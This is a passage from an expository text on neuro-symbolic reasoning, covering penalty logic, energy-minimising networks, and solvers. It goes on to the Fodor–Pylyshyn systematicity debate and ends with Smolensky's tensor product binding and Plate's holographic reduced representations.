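Blutner also explains how to translate in the other direction. A positive weight between two units stands for the belief that both are true, and a negative weight for the belief that they are not both true. The size of the weight is the penalty for breaking the belief. In Blutner's example, units 1 and 2 have a weight of 0.2 between them, units 1 and 3 have 0.1, and units 2 and 3 have −1. Each unit also has a bias of 0.5 towards being on. If unit 1 is held on, the total penalty is 0.6 with only unit 2 added, 0.7 with only unit 3, 1 with both and 1.3 with neither. The lowest penalty gives the network's answer, which is that 2 is true and 3 is false. In principle, this answers the complaint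 that nobody can read the knowledge in a network, at least for networks with symmetric weights, but it produces one weighted belief per connection, and a list of thousands of these is not much easier to read than the weights themselves.

### Beliefs that conflict

Beliefs that have penalties don't need to be consistent with one another. Pinkas (1991), in *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks*, developed this idea into penalty logic. Each belief is a formula with a positive number as its penalty. The preferred truth assignments are those with the lowest total penalty for the beliefs they violate. A conclusion follows if it is true in every preferred assignment.

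A standard puzzle about default rules, which allow exceptions, shows how this works. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both. Let both rules have a penalty of 10, and let Q, R and P stand for Quaker, Republican and pacifist. The energy is

10Q(1 − P) + 10RP

In the network, the pacifist unit has a weight of 10 from the Quaker unit and a weight of −10 from the Republican unit. If Nixon is known only to be a Quaker, the pacifist unit switches on. If he is known to be both a Quaker and a Republican, the energy is 10 whether the pacifist unit is on or off, so no conclusion about his pacifism follows in penalty logic. New information has removed an earlier conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary logic. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. If the Quaker rule has a penalty of 12 instead, the energy is 12 with the pacifist unit off and 10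 with it on, so the lower-energy conclusion is that Nixon is a pacifist.

Letting the network settle once is not enough to tell these cases apart, because in the tied case it would still stop with P either on or off, which would look like a firm answer. One solution is to let it settle once with P held on and once with P held off, then compare the two energies. This works only if each run reaches its lowest-energy state.

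The penalties add up, so several weak beliefs can outweigh a stronger one. Suppose one witness reports that Bill and Carol both came to a meeting, with a penalty of 10. A second witness says that Bill stayed away, with a penalty of 5, and a third says that Carol did, with a penalty of 7. Believing the first witness gives a total penalty of 12 and believing the other two gives 10, so the best conclusion is that neither Bill nor Carol came. In many other systems for handling inconsistency, beliefs have ranks instead, and no number of lower-ranked beliefs can overrule a higher one. Those systems would believe the first witness. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Lang and Schiex pointed out this contrast in *Penalty logic and its link with Dempster-Shafer theory* (2013), which formalised Pinkas's logic further. They also suggested that, if sources make mistakes independently, a penalty can represent the probability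 that its source is wrong, on a logarithmic scale, with larger penalties for more reliable sources.

Pinkas also wanted networks to acquire beliefs from data. *Representation and Learning of Propositional Knowledge in Symmetric Connectionist Networks* (Pinkas, 1991) presents a procedure that builds a network for an unknown formula from examples of truth assignments that satisfy it. The same inference engine could then run on knowledge written down by an expert or learned from examples.

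### Fitting a first-order proof into a network

All of this work used propositional logic. First-order logic is harder because a proof can be of any length, and no procedure can decide in every case whether one exists. In *Constructing Proofs in Symmetric Networks*, Pinkas avoided the problem by limiting the proof's length to k. His network contains k empty lines for clauses, along with constraints that only a valid proof can satisfy. The user fixes the question in the first line, and the network fills in the others.

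Pinkas's propositional example has four known clauses: "A", "not A or B or C", "not B or D" and "not C or D". The question is whether D follows. It does, because A implies that B or C is true, and either of them implies D. In the network's final state, the lines run backwards from the question:

| Line | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | lines 2 and 3, cancelling A |
| 2 | A | known |
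| 3 | not A or D | lines 4 and 5, cancelling C |
| 4 | not C or D | known |
| 5 | not A or C or D | lines 6 and 7, cancelling B |
| 6 | not B or D | known |
| 7 | not A or B or C | known |

Ballard's network could not have found this proof, because it lets each literal cancel only one other. Two of the known clauses contain D, but the negated question contains "not D" only once.

In the search, one unit per line represents whether that line is part of the proof, and a bias favours switching on the unit for line 1. Each line in the proof must be a known clause, a copy of another line or the result of combining the next two lines. If it combines the next two, both must also be in the proof and meet the same requirement. If no proof of length k exists, the unit for line 1 is off in the lowest-energy state despite its bias.

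Pinkas used a pool of spare units, which he called instances, to bind symbols to positions in clauses. Two literals cancel if they have opposite signs and share an instance. In the first-order version, which the paper only sketches, instances can also fill positions inside other instances. To cancel "x is a parent" against "Anne is not a parent", the network must use the same instance for both. This works only if the instance can meet the requirements of both clauses, in which case x takes the value Anne. A rule can appear on several lines with a different value each time, so the network does not need a copy of it for each person.

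The number of units and connections in one part of the network grows with the cube of k, the permitted length of a proof, so doubling k makes that part about eight times larger. The rest grows in proportion to the number of known clauses. The designer can add small penalties so that proofs that are shorter or use more reliable premises have lower energy. Pinkas proposed these penalties to handle inconsistent knowledge, but he gave no simulation results for the proof network. Every additional constraint also makes the energy function harder to minimise.

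### Why networks get stuck

The translations show that the right answer has the lowest energy, but they do not show how to find it. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues used penalty logic to express the problem of finding the largest group of points in a graph that are all connected to each other. For each point, they included the belief that it is in the group, with a penalty of 1 for violating that belief, and they used unbreakable rules to exclude unconnected pairs. This problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists. A network that always found its lowest-energy state quickly would be such an algorithm.

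Pinkas and Dechter noted in *Improving Connectionist Energy Minimization* that even reaching a local minimum can take exponentially many steps under Hopfield's rule. They added that for a Boltzmann machine, a cooling schedule slow enough to reach the lowest state is hard to find, so in practice the machine is not guaranteed to reach that state even in exponential time.

They found a better method for networks without loops. Each unit computes the lowest energy its branch can reach if the unit above it is on, and the lowest if that unit is off. These two numbers pass from the ends of the branches to the root. The root is then set to the state with the lowest total energy, and the choices pass back down. This finds the lowest energy in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network.

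If a network has loops, the method fixes a few units so that the rest form trees. Pinkas and Dechter gave an example with five units:

E = 50AB − 200BC − 100AC − 3AD − 3DE − 3AE + 0.1(A + B + C) + 4(D + E)

With all units off, the energy is 0, and switching on any single unit raises it, so Hopfield's rule is stuck. The improved method fixes A at off and solves the rest together, which switches on B and C and lowers the energy to −199.8. A then has a strongly positive input and switches on, lowering the energy to −249.7. Hopfield's rule would be stuck here too, because switching on D or E alone raises the energy by 1. Switching on both lowers it by 1, to −250.7, and the tree method finds this because it considers them together.

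Even this method guarantees the lowest-energy state only for trees. An exact version for networks with loops has to try every combination of values for the fixed units, so its running time grows exponentially with their number. Pinkas and Dechter also proved that, in a network with loops, no deterministic rule shared by every unit can guarantee the lowest-energy state from every starting state. Their proof uses a ring of six units whose lowest-energy states alternate between on and off. If all the units start in the same state and update in a suitable order, opposite units always receive the same input and so end up in the same state, whereas in the lowest-energy states they differ. A random rule can make opposite units differ, but it isn't certain to find a lowest-energy state.

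### Hill climbing and purpose-built solvers

A program can do the same search without a network. It keeps a table of true and false values, counts the broken clauses and repeatedly flips the value that reduces the count most. This is hill climbing, the same procedure as lowering a network's energy one unit at a time. Pinkas and Dechter described methods of this kind as sequential versions of energy minimisation, and noted that they had recently done well on large scheduling and satisfiability problems. One of the best known was GSAT, which Bart Selman, Hector Levesque and David Mitchell published in 1992. Researchers later guided its search by attaching penalties to clauses, much as in penalty logic. In 1993 Pinkas derived a hill-climbing algorithm for satisfiability from his networks, and he expected a parallel version to perform extremely well on average, even on large, hard random problems.

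Conventional solvers eventually overtook both networks and simple hill climbing on most practical problems. A modern solver chooses a value for one variable and works out what follows from it. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the choices responsible, adds a clause that rules out that combination for the rest of the search, and goes back. A hill-climbing program is guided only by the number of clauses currently broken. A conventional solver can also prove that a problem has no solution. When a network settles above zero energy, the problem may have no solution or the network may be stuck. Solvers of this kind can handle some industrial problems with millions of variables. The networks' main promised advantage, that all their units could work at once, was also lost when researchers simulated them on ordinary computers.

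Researchers later tried to train networks to do the search itself. In 2019, Daniel Selsam and colleagues introduced NeuroSAT, a network trained only to classify problems as satisfiable or not, using examples labelled by a conventional solver. It passes messages between units for literals and units for clauses, and a satisfying assignment can often be read from its activity. By running for more steps, it could solve larger problems than those it had trained on, but it could not compete with the best conventional solvers.

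### Logical Boltzmann Machines

In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning and Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2023), Tran and d'Avila Garcez returned to Pinkas's idea with a simpler network. A restricted Boltzmann machine has one layer of visible units and one of hidden units, with connections only between the layers. All the units in one layer can therefore update at once, which makes the network easier to train than a general Boltzmann machine.

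To build what they called a Logical Boltzmann Machine, Tran and d'Avila Garcez rewrite each formula as a list of alternatives, of which at most one can be true at a time. "If A and B, then C" becomes "not A", or "A and not B", or "A and B and C". Each alternative gets a hidden unit that switches on only when its whole pattern is present. For the last one, the energy is

h(3 − ε − A − B − C)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. As ε approaches 1, this becomes the hidden unit in the worked example above. With ε at 0.5, it is half of Blutner's version. In any state that satisfies the formula, exactly one of the three hidden units can lower the energy, and it does so by ε. In the only state that breaks the formula, with A and B on and C off, none can.

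Tran and d'Avila Garcez first tested whether the machine could find every solution to a formula. The formula required 20 variables to be true, along with at least one of 10 others, which gives 1,023 solutions among about a billion possible assignments. The machine found them all in 68 seconds, after about 7.5 million samples, or 0.75% of the possibilities. Everything it accepted as a solution was correct. The test was easier than the percentage suggests, because the formula directly requires 20 of the variables to be true. A program that fixed those first would have only 1,024 assignments left to check, and all but one are solutions. With 30 required variables, the share fell to 0.37%, but the number of samples rose to about four billion because there were about a trillion possible assignments.

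Tran and d'Avila Garcez also tried the method on random satisfiability problems. They let each variable take any value between 0 and 1, instead of switching units on and off, and used standard optimisation software to minimise a smoothed version of the energy. More smoothing made the energy landscape easier to move across but reduced the difference in energy between good and perfect solutions, a trade-off similar to choosing the temperature in a Boltzmann machine. The method solved problems with up to about 200 variables, which they described as far worse than symbolic solvers could do. They suggested adding the solvers' backtracking techniques.

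The machine did better at learning. Tran and d'Avila Garcez used it on seven standard data sets, including molecules that may cause mutations, a chess endgame, relationships in a university department and four properties of possible Alzheimer's drugs. They used rules to set some of the starting weights, then trained all the weights on examples. For comparison, they tested Aleph, a symbolic program that learns rules, CILP++, a neural-symbolic system that uses if-then rules, and an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine that received no rules. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

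| Data set | Aleph | CILP++ | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations | 80.85 | 91.70 | 95.55 | **96.28** |
| Chess endgame | 99.60 | 98.42 | 99.70 | **99.80** |
| University | 84.91 | 70.01 | 89.14 | **89.43** |
| Alzheimer's: amine | 78.71 | 78.99 | **79.13** | 78.25 |
| Alzheimer's: acetyl | **69.46** | 65.47 | 62.93 | 66.82 |
| Alzheimer's: memory | 68.57 | 60.44 | 68.54 | **71.84** |
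| Alzheimer's: toxicity | 80.50 | 81.73 | 82.71 | **84.95** |

The machine with rules came first on five of the seven tasks. On three of those five, it beat the same type of network without rules by less than one percentage point, and the error margins overlapped. The rules helped most on the last three Alzheimer's tasks, where they added two to four points, though Aleph still scored higher on one of them.

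## What did Fodor and Pylyshyn argue against neural networks?

Touretzky and Hinton had built networks that stored explicit facts and rules, but most connectionists hoped to explain thinking without them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that this could not work. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988), they compared connectionist models of the mind with "classical" ones, which treat thinking as a computer's kind of work, carried out on structured symbolic expressions. Their subject was the human mind, and they had little interest in which kind of machine is more useful. Their main argument runs as follows:

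1. Human thought is productive and systematic. There is no fixed limit to the thoughts a person can have, and whoever can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John".
2. A classical system explains this. Its complex expressions contain their parts, and its rules act on the form of an expression, so the same parts and rules that produce one of these thoughts also produce the other.
3. The representations in a connectionist network have no parts of this kind. The only relation between two nodes is that activity in one affects activity in the other.
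4. A network therefore faces a dilemma. Either it leaves systematicity unexplained, or it stores structured expressions and applies rules to their form. In the second case the mind is a classical system, and the network only describes the hardware it runs on.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that neural networks might explain how the brain implements classical computations, just as electronics explains how a computer runs a program. But they argued that this would not give connectionists a new theory of thinking.

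### Two machines that infer P from "P and Q"

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the difference between neural networks and classical machines with one of the simplest inferences in logic, from "P and Q" to P. In their example network, a node for "A and B" is connected to a node for A and switches it on when active. Their classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P.

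The expression "A and B" on the tape literally contains the expression "A", while the network's node for "A and B" is only connected to the node for A. The labels on the nodes are there just to help the human reader, and swapping them wouldn't change how the network behaves. The classical rule also covers expressions of any complexity, because P can stand for anything. For example, it derives "A or B or C" from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)".

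The example network was a simplified version of Ballard's theorem prover. In Ballard's design, a mechanical procedure turns the labels into wiring, so the labels matter when the network is built but have no effect once it is running.

Since every node is a separate item, a network could have a connection from "P and Q and R" to P but none from "P and Q" to P. It could make this kind of inference from statements with three or five parts but not from those with two or four. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that people don't have gaps like this. Nobody infers "John went" from "John and Mary went" and "John and Mary and Susan and Sally went" but not from "John and Mary and Susan went".

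A designer could avoid the gaps by putting in all the right connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted this, but argued that a theory of the mind also has to explain what mechanism ensures that only systematic minds develop. The only such mechanism they knew of was a classical architecture.

### How systematic is human thought?

The productivity claim came from linguistics. An English speaker can easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, where a dog chases a cat that has eaten a rat that lived in the house, and the sentence remains English however many clauses are added. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a classical machine can support this open-ended ability because its memory is separate from its program. Its memory can be expanded without changing its rules, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections and so changes the machine.

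Connectionists could deny that human ability is unlimited. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led the main connectionist research group of the time, pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory, since people easily follow other sentences with clauses inside clauses. But they admitted that no argument could force anyone to attribute finite performance to an unlimited ability, so they relied on systematicity instead, which does not require ability to be unlimited.

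Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted native speakers with someone who has memorised a huge phrase book. The phrase-book learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then anyone who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn were also "prepared to bet" that the same is true of animals. They expected that an animal able to learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger, but they offered no experiments to support this.

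Critics have objected to the lack of evidence for systematicity, and some have called it a myth. Others have offered counterexamples to the strongest version of the claim, which says that anyone who can think that a has some relation to b can also think that b has that relation to a, whatever a, b and the relation are. For example, it is not obvious that everyone who can think "John drank the water" can make sense of "the water drank John". In *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* (2020), the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves were unsure how systematic natural languages are, and that Fodor thought even a little systematicity was enough for his argument, because rival theories were compatible with thought not being systematic at all. On this reading, the task is to explain why thought is as systematic as it is.

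Aizawa also traced the idea to earlier evidence about language. Noam Chomsky observed in 1964 that most of the sentences people say and hear are new to them, and that they understand them immediately. A child who has heard a limited sample of English can therefore understand many other sentences, as one would expect if the abilities to understand different sentences depend on each other. This supports a broad form of systematicity in language, but it is weaker evidence about animals or about thoughts that people don't put into words.

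Another complaint was that the claim of systematicity assumes its own conclusion. Fodor and Pylyshyn had written that the abilities to have certain thoughts are "intrinsically connected", which might seem to mean that the thoughts share parts. Aizawa suggested a neutral reading, in which a person would not have one of the abilities without the other. In 2009 Brian McLaughlin, a philosopher who had worked with Fodor, defended the claim in similar terms, as a set of psychological laws about which abilities go together. He argued that these laws hold for thought in general. A connectionist can accept this version of the claim without accepting anything about parts, and still dispute how best to explain it.

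Some philosophers instead argued that systematicity is part of what it means to have thoughts, so a creature with only isolated abilities would not count as thinking. McLaughlin replied that this would make the challenge harder for connectionists, because any theory of thought would then have to account for systematicity.

### Do classical systems have to be systematic?

Aizawa gives a simple argument for the classical explanation. Suppose a mind can have four thoughts: that John loves John, that John loves Mary, that Mary loves John and that Mary loves Mary. If each thought has its own unstructured symbol, such as one of the four suits in a pack of cards, then losing the symbol for "John loves Mary" has no effect on the symbol for "Mary loves John". If the mind instead builds the thoughts from symbols for John, Mary and "loves", then losing any of these symbols removes both thoughts. Building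 thoughts this way also explains, without an extra assumption, why the linked thoughts are about the same people and the same relation.

In earlier work, however, Aizawa had argued that this standard of explanation is so high that classical systems also fail to meet it. Suppose, for example, that a classical system builds sentences by taking a name from a list of subjects, adding "loves", and taking a name from a list of objects. If John is only on the subject list and Mary only on the object list, the system can produce "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". It is therefore not systematic, even though its expressions have parts and its rules act on form.

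Fodor and Pylyshyn's own derivation avoids this because it assumes that "John" and "Mary" belong to the same category of phrase, which can appear on either side of the verb. They cited evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage of treating subject and object phrases differently. This evidence supports the assumption about human grammar, but the assumption does not follow from having a classical architecture.

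The classical account still has the advantage of simplicity. One assumption about categories covers every pair of names, including names the system acquires later, while a network with a separate node for each thought needs a new assumption for each pair. But this simplicity does not show that classical minds must be systematic and that other minds can be systematic only by accident.

### Does spreading a concept over many units help?

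The example network had one node per statement, which many connectionists considered unrepresentative because they used distributed representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this made no difference, because spreading a node over a hundred units doesn't give it meaningful parts. Even when the units do have meanings, they need not be parts of the representation in the way that words are parts of a sentence. A pattern for "cup" might include a unit for "has a handle", but that unit represents a property of cups, whereas the word "Mary" is a piece of the sentence "John loves Mary".

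They also considered the proposal by Hinton and colleagues to combine each item with its role. "John loves Mary" would then be a set of three features: John as the one who loves or hates, loves, and Mary as the one who is loved or hated. Now add "Bill hates Sally". The six features together are

John as agent, loves, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hates, Sally as patient

where the agent is the one who loves or hates and the patient is the one on the receiving end. But "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" has the same six features, and so does "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". This is the problem of the red square and the blue circle again, with whole statements in place of shapes.

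More specific features, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", would tell these cases apart, but the network would need roughly as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cited the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about as many grammatical twenty-word English sentences as seconds in the history of the universe. Such features also would not explain systematicity, because "John as agent" and "John as patient" have nothing in common except their spelling, so a network could have one without the other.

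The philosopher David Chalmers thought that the argument failed at this point. *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990) gives what he called the simplest refutation, and *Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993) gives a fuller version. Fodor and Pylyshyn first argue that networks with one node per concept cannot represent structure, and then that distributed networks are no different. Every network is of one kind or the other, so if the argument works, no network can represent structure. But a network can implement a Turing machine, an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, at least if the tape is finite. Everyone in the debate agreed that such a network can represent structure, so the argument leads to a false conclusion.

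Chalmers compared Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument to that of a scientist who claims to prove that life could not arise on any planet. When someone mentions the Earth, she replies that she meant any other planet. If nothing in the proof refers to the Earth, adding an exception afterwards does not repair it. A change that exempted the Earth might exempt other planets too.

This reading of the 1988 paper is a little harsh. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that a network could have structured representations by implementing a Turing machine, and that their target was networks whose nodes are themselves the mind's representations. Read that way, their argument is that only systems whose representations literally contain their parts can represent structure, and that any network with such representations implements a classical system. Chalmers considered this version and objected that it assumes the main point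 at issue. He was right that Fodor and Pylyshyn gave little support for the word "only". They examined a few ways a pattern of activity might carry structure, found that each failed, and said that nobody had suggested a better one.

Chalmers also explained why the network that implements a Turing machine escapes Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. In their examples, each concept has a fixed place in the network, so the network can combine concepts only by switching on several places at once, which loses their order. On a Turing machine's tape, the same symbol can appear in different squares at different times. Distributed networks can have this flexibility without a tape, because the pattern for John can vary with John's role in the sentence. By 1990, several researchers had built networks like this, including Smolensky, with his tensor products, and Chalmers had trained one to turn active sentences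 into passive ones without first taking them apart.

### Does it matter if a network is only an implementation?

Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, then at the University of Edinburgh, replied to the argument in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990). They pointed out that connectionists had been using structured representations for years, citing Hinton's work from 1981, Touretzky and Hinton's rule interpreter and Derthick's μKLONE. The use of such representations therefore could not be what separated connectionists from classicists. Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of some of this work and had mentioned Touretzky's BoltzCONS as an example of a network used to implement a classical system. Chater and Oaksford agreed with that description but denied that it made networks irrelevant to psychology.

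In their view, the real disagreement was whether scientists can fully describe thinking without mentioning the machinery that carries it out. One test is speed. Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, so a mental process that takes less than a second has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this rules out only the absurd idea that the brain runs programs the way an electronic computer does, and that classical systems can also do many things at once. Chater and Oaksford replied with a method of addition: subtract 1 from the second number, add 1 to the first, and repeat until the second number is 0. The method is correct, but it takes a million rounds to add a million to a million. Most people can do this sum in under a second, so facts about the hardware can rule out a theory of how people add.

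Fodor and Pylyshyn noted that classical computers, not only neural networks, can resist damage if they spread their records over a large area. Chater and Oaksford answered that this does not explain why damaged memory often produces a related item instead of nothing. The overlapping patterns of a distributed network explain these errors.

Chater and Oaksford also thought that everyday reasoning had too many exceptions for explicit rules. Someone who sees Fred walk past the window every morning at nine concludes that he is going to buy a newspaper, but not on Christmas Day, when there are no papers, or if he is being mugged or already reading a paper. A classical system would need an endless list of such exceptions. A network with overlapping patterns reaches some default conclusions automatically, and specific knowledge can override them. Chater and Oaksford admitted that their example was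 a toy and that the connectionist work was at an early stage, so it showed only a possible advantage.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had conceded that a rule system can behave in a graded or random way because its rules interact with the properties of the hardware. Chater and Oaksford took this as an admission that a theory of behaviour has to include the hardware. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have said that it has to include both the rules and the hardware, and that the theory of reasoning is the part that describes the symbols. The choice between these views depends on how much of human thinking follows the form of expressions, which Fodor and Pylyshyn did not measure in their 1988 paper.

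Chalmers added that structure is only one aspect of the mind, so a network that handled sentences in a classical way might still offer a new theory of perception, memory, categorisation or movement control. As an analogy, he imagined two behaviourists telling Fodor that, because people undeniably learn by conditioning, any theory of the mind must either ignore this fact or merely implement behaviourism. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks might account for some mental processes, probably those that draw statistical inferences, but doubted that these made up much of thinking.

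### Explaining an ability and having it

In their 1988 paper, Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network with enough units can produce almost any pattern of outputs from its inputs, but argued that connectionist theory gives no reason to expect systematic behaviour. If a mind is just a collection of connected nodes, any collection is a possible mind, so minds with gaps in their abilities should be common.

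Fodor and McLaughlin sharpened the distinction in 1990, when they rejected Smolensky's tensor products as an answer. They argued that a designer can wire a network so that it can represent "a has relation R to b" if and only if it can represent "b has relation R to a", but could just as easily tie the first ability to an unrelated one. Being a network therefore does not explain why the first network is systematic. They wanted an architecture that makes systematicity necessary.

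Chalmers replied that a human brain with slightly different wiring might not be systematic either, yet nobody concludes that human systematicity is an accident. The law, if there is one, is that brains developing under normal conditions become systematic. He therefore wanted a connectionist theory to identify a property that makes any network that has it systematic, and to explain why networks acquire that property as they develop across the range of normal environments. He thought that by 1993 connectionists had examples of such properties but no such explanation, because psychologists understood development too poorly.

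The difference also affects what an experiment can settle. A trained network that handles every new combination correctly refutes the claim that such networks always have gaps, but it does not by itself answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. They could say either that training had produced a classical system or that the success still lacked an explanation. This is partly why it was generally unclear whether the many networks offered as answers had met the challenge, as *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes. To find out, researchers had to look at how a network represented a sentence as well as whether it got the answer right.

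## Can one vector hold a structured expression?

Hinton and colleagues had proposed combining the pattern for each item with a pattern for its role, but had not said how to combine the two or how to separate them again. Paul Smolensky, at the University of Colorado, worked out both operations in 1987. He published a short overview in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1988) and the full theory in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990).

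### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky first describes a structure as a set of fillers in roles. The string "cab", for example, has c in first position, a in second and b in third. Each filler and each role gets its own vector, a list of unit activities. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is a table of products called the tensor product, or outer product, with one unit for each entry. The code for the whole structure is the sum of these tables:

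s = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

where f is a filler, r its role and ⊗ the tensor product.

To keep the example small, we can treat the verb in "cats chase dogs" as part of the roles, which leaves only a chaser and a chased. We can represent cats as (1, 2), dogs as (3, 1), the chaser role as (2, 1) and the chased role as (1, 1). In the table below, each pair of numbers in brackets is one row of products.

| Sentence | Chaser binding | Chased binding | Sum |
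|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (2, 1), (4, 2) | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (5, 4), (5, 3) |
| dogs chase cats | (6, 3), (2, 1) | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (7, 4), (4, 3) |

The two sentences have different codes, whereas adding the word vectors without roles gives (4, 3) for both.

To recover a filler, the network needs a second vector for each role, called its dual. Multiplying a dual by a role vector, number by number, and adding the results gives 1 for the dual's own role and 0 for every other role. The dual of the chaser role is (1, −1), because it gives 2 − 1 = 1 for the chaser role and 1 − 1 = 0 for the chased role. Applying it to the rows of "cats chase dogs" gives 5 − 4 = 1 and 5 − 3 = 2, which is the vector for cats. The dual of the chased role is (−1, 2), which gives −5 + 8 = 3 and −5 + 6 = 1, the vector for dogs. Both fillers are recovered exactly, even though the two bindings share all four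 units.

Duals exist only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many role units as roles, so adding a third role to the example would require a third number in each role vector. A network can avoid computing the dual by using the role vector itself, but this mixes in the other fillers unless the role vectors are at right angles. In the example, retrieving the chaser this way gives (14, 13), a mix of cats and dogs in a ratio of five to three.

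A network can therefore store more roles than it has role units if it tolerates some error. Smolensky calculated how the error grows when the role vectors point in random directions. He estimated that interference from the other fillers becomes as strong as the correct filler at about 13 bindings with 100 role units and about 40 with 1,000. The estimate is pessimistic because it adds up the sizes of all the errors, many of which would cancel in practice. By contrast, a network with a separate group of units for each position stores everything perfectly until its groups run out, and then can store nothing more.

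The same units can bind and unbind, using connections that multiply two activities, like those in Hinton's 1981 design for recognising shapes. The number of bindings such a network can create at once depends on how many copies of the filler and role units it has, and the number it can hold depends on how many role units are in each copy. Smolensky thought this separation suited human vision, in which people hold a rich scene in mind but seem to bind features to places in only one small region at a time, taking about 50 milliseconds for each region.

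### The choice of roles

Fodor and Pylyshyn had complained that "John as agent" and "John as patient" have nothing in common except their spelling. A tensor product builds both from the same vector for John, using the same operation. Their other complaint, about holding two statements at once, is harder to answer. If a network adds the code for "birds chase worms" to the code for "cats chase dogs", the chaser role holds cats plus birds and the chased role holds dogs plus worms. Adding the codes for "cats chase worms" and "birds chase dogs" gives the same result.

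Smolensky avoided this kind of confusion by choosing roles that depend on context. Cats can fill the role "chaser of dogs", whose vector can itself be the product of the vector for dogs and a vector for chasing. The code for the sentence is then a product of three vectors, and the two pairs of statements no longer have the same total. Roles that depend on context can still cause confusion. For example, if each letter's role is the two letters next to it, the strings "aaa" and "aaaa" contain the same kinds of binding.

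The roles also limit what the rest of the network can learn. Suppose colour and shape are two separate roles. The codes for a red square and a blue circle add up to the same total as the codes for a red circle and a blue square, so a single layer of connections cannot give the four objects arbitrary responses. Hinton and colleagues had pointed out this limit. Smolensky proved that such a layer can learn any set of responses if the stored structures have no overlap of this kind, and he expected that networks would need hidden units for the other cases.

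### Trees, and the cost of nesting

Smolensky extended the method to trees by making each role a path from the top. In the tree (a (b c)), a fills the role "left", b fills "right, then left" and c fills "right, then right". Multiplying the whole code once by a fixed table of weights can then extract the left or right half of a tree, or join two trees under a new top. BoltzCONS, Touretzky's network for lists and trees, had to follow pointers from cell to cell, whereas one operation on a whole tensor product code can show whether and where an item appears in the tree.

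The code grows quickly with nesting, because binding a whole code to a further role multiplies the number of units by the number of role units. If fillers and roles each have 10 units, a simple statement takes 100 units, a statement about that statement takes 1,000, and the next two levels take 10,000 and 100,000. Smolensky called this growth "potentially prohibitive" and suggested limiting the depth of nesting, for example to four levels. A later scheme by Géraldine Legendre, Smolensky and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a gradual one. Two other researchers looked for ways to keep the code the same size at any depth.

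### Folding the product back into one vector

Tony Plate developed one of these at the University of Toronto. Plate first published it in 1991 and gave the full account in *Holographic Reduced Representations* (1995). He kept Smolensky's products but added them up in groups, so that binding two vectors of n numbers produces a vector of n numbers again. The operation is circular convolution:

tⱼ = Σₖ cₖ xⱼ₋ₖ

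Here c and x are the vectors to bind, t is the result, and the positions wrap around, so the position before the first is the last. This adds the table of products along diagonals that run off one edge and come back on the other. The four numbers for "cats chase dogs" above become 5 + 3 = 8 and 4 + 5 = 9, or (8, 9), and those for "dogs chase cats" become (10, 8).

Two numbers are far too few to get the words back. Plate's method relies on long vectors of random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1/n, which makes the length of each vector about 1. To recover x, the network combines c with the result in a similar way:

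yⱼ = Σₖ cₖ tₖ₊ⱼ

Each number in x comes back multiplied by the sum of the squares of the numbers in c, which is about 1. The other terms are products of unrelated random numbers, as likely to be negative as positive, so they mostly cancel. But by Plate's formulas, the noise they leave in each number is about as large as the number itself.

A vector this noisy is still easy to recognise if it is long enough. Similarity can be scored so that vectors pointing the same way get 1 and unrelated vectors get 0 on average. Under Plate's assumptions, an item recovered from a sum of three bound pairs scores about 0.5 against the correct item. With 512 numbers per vector, the best match among a thousand wrong items would typically score only about 0.15. A separate clean-up memory therefore compares the noisy vector with every item the system knows and returns the closest one.

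The clean-up memory also explains how one vector can contain several others of the same length. The sum stores the vectors only roughly, but with enough information to pick each one out of a list. Picking one item out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so three pairs, or six items, take about 60 bits. Plate judged that 512 numbers could hold that comfortably, although it is very little information for that many numbers.

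In this system, "Mark ate the fish" is the sum of a vector for eating, the eater role bound to Mark, and the eaten role bound to the fish. The sum has the same number of dimensions as the vector for Mark, so it can fill a role in "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", and that sentence can fill a role in a longer one. To find out who ate in the hunger sentence, a network can unbind both levels at once, which is fast but noisy. It can also unbind the inner statement, clean it up and then look for the eater. This is more accurate but works only if the clean-up memory already contains "Mark ate the fish", so each new statement has to be stored there.

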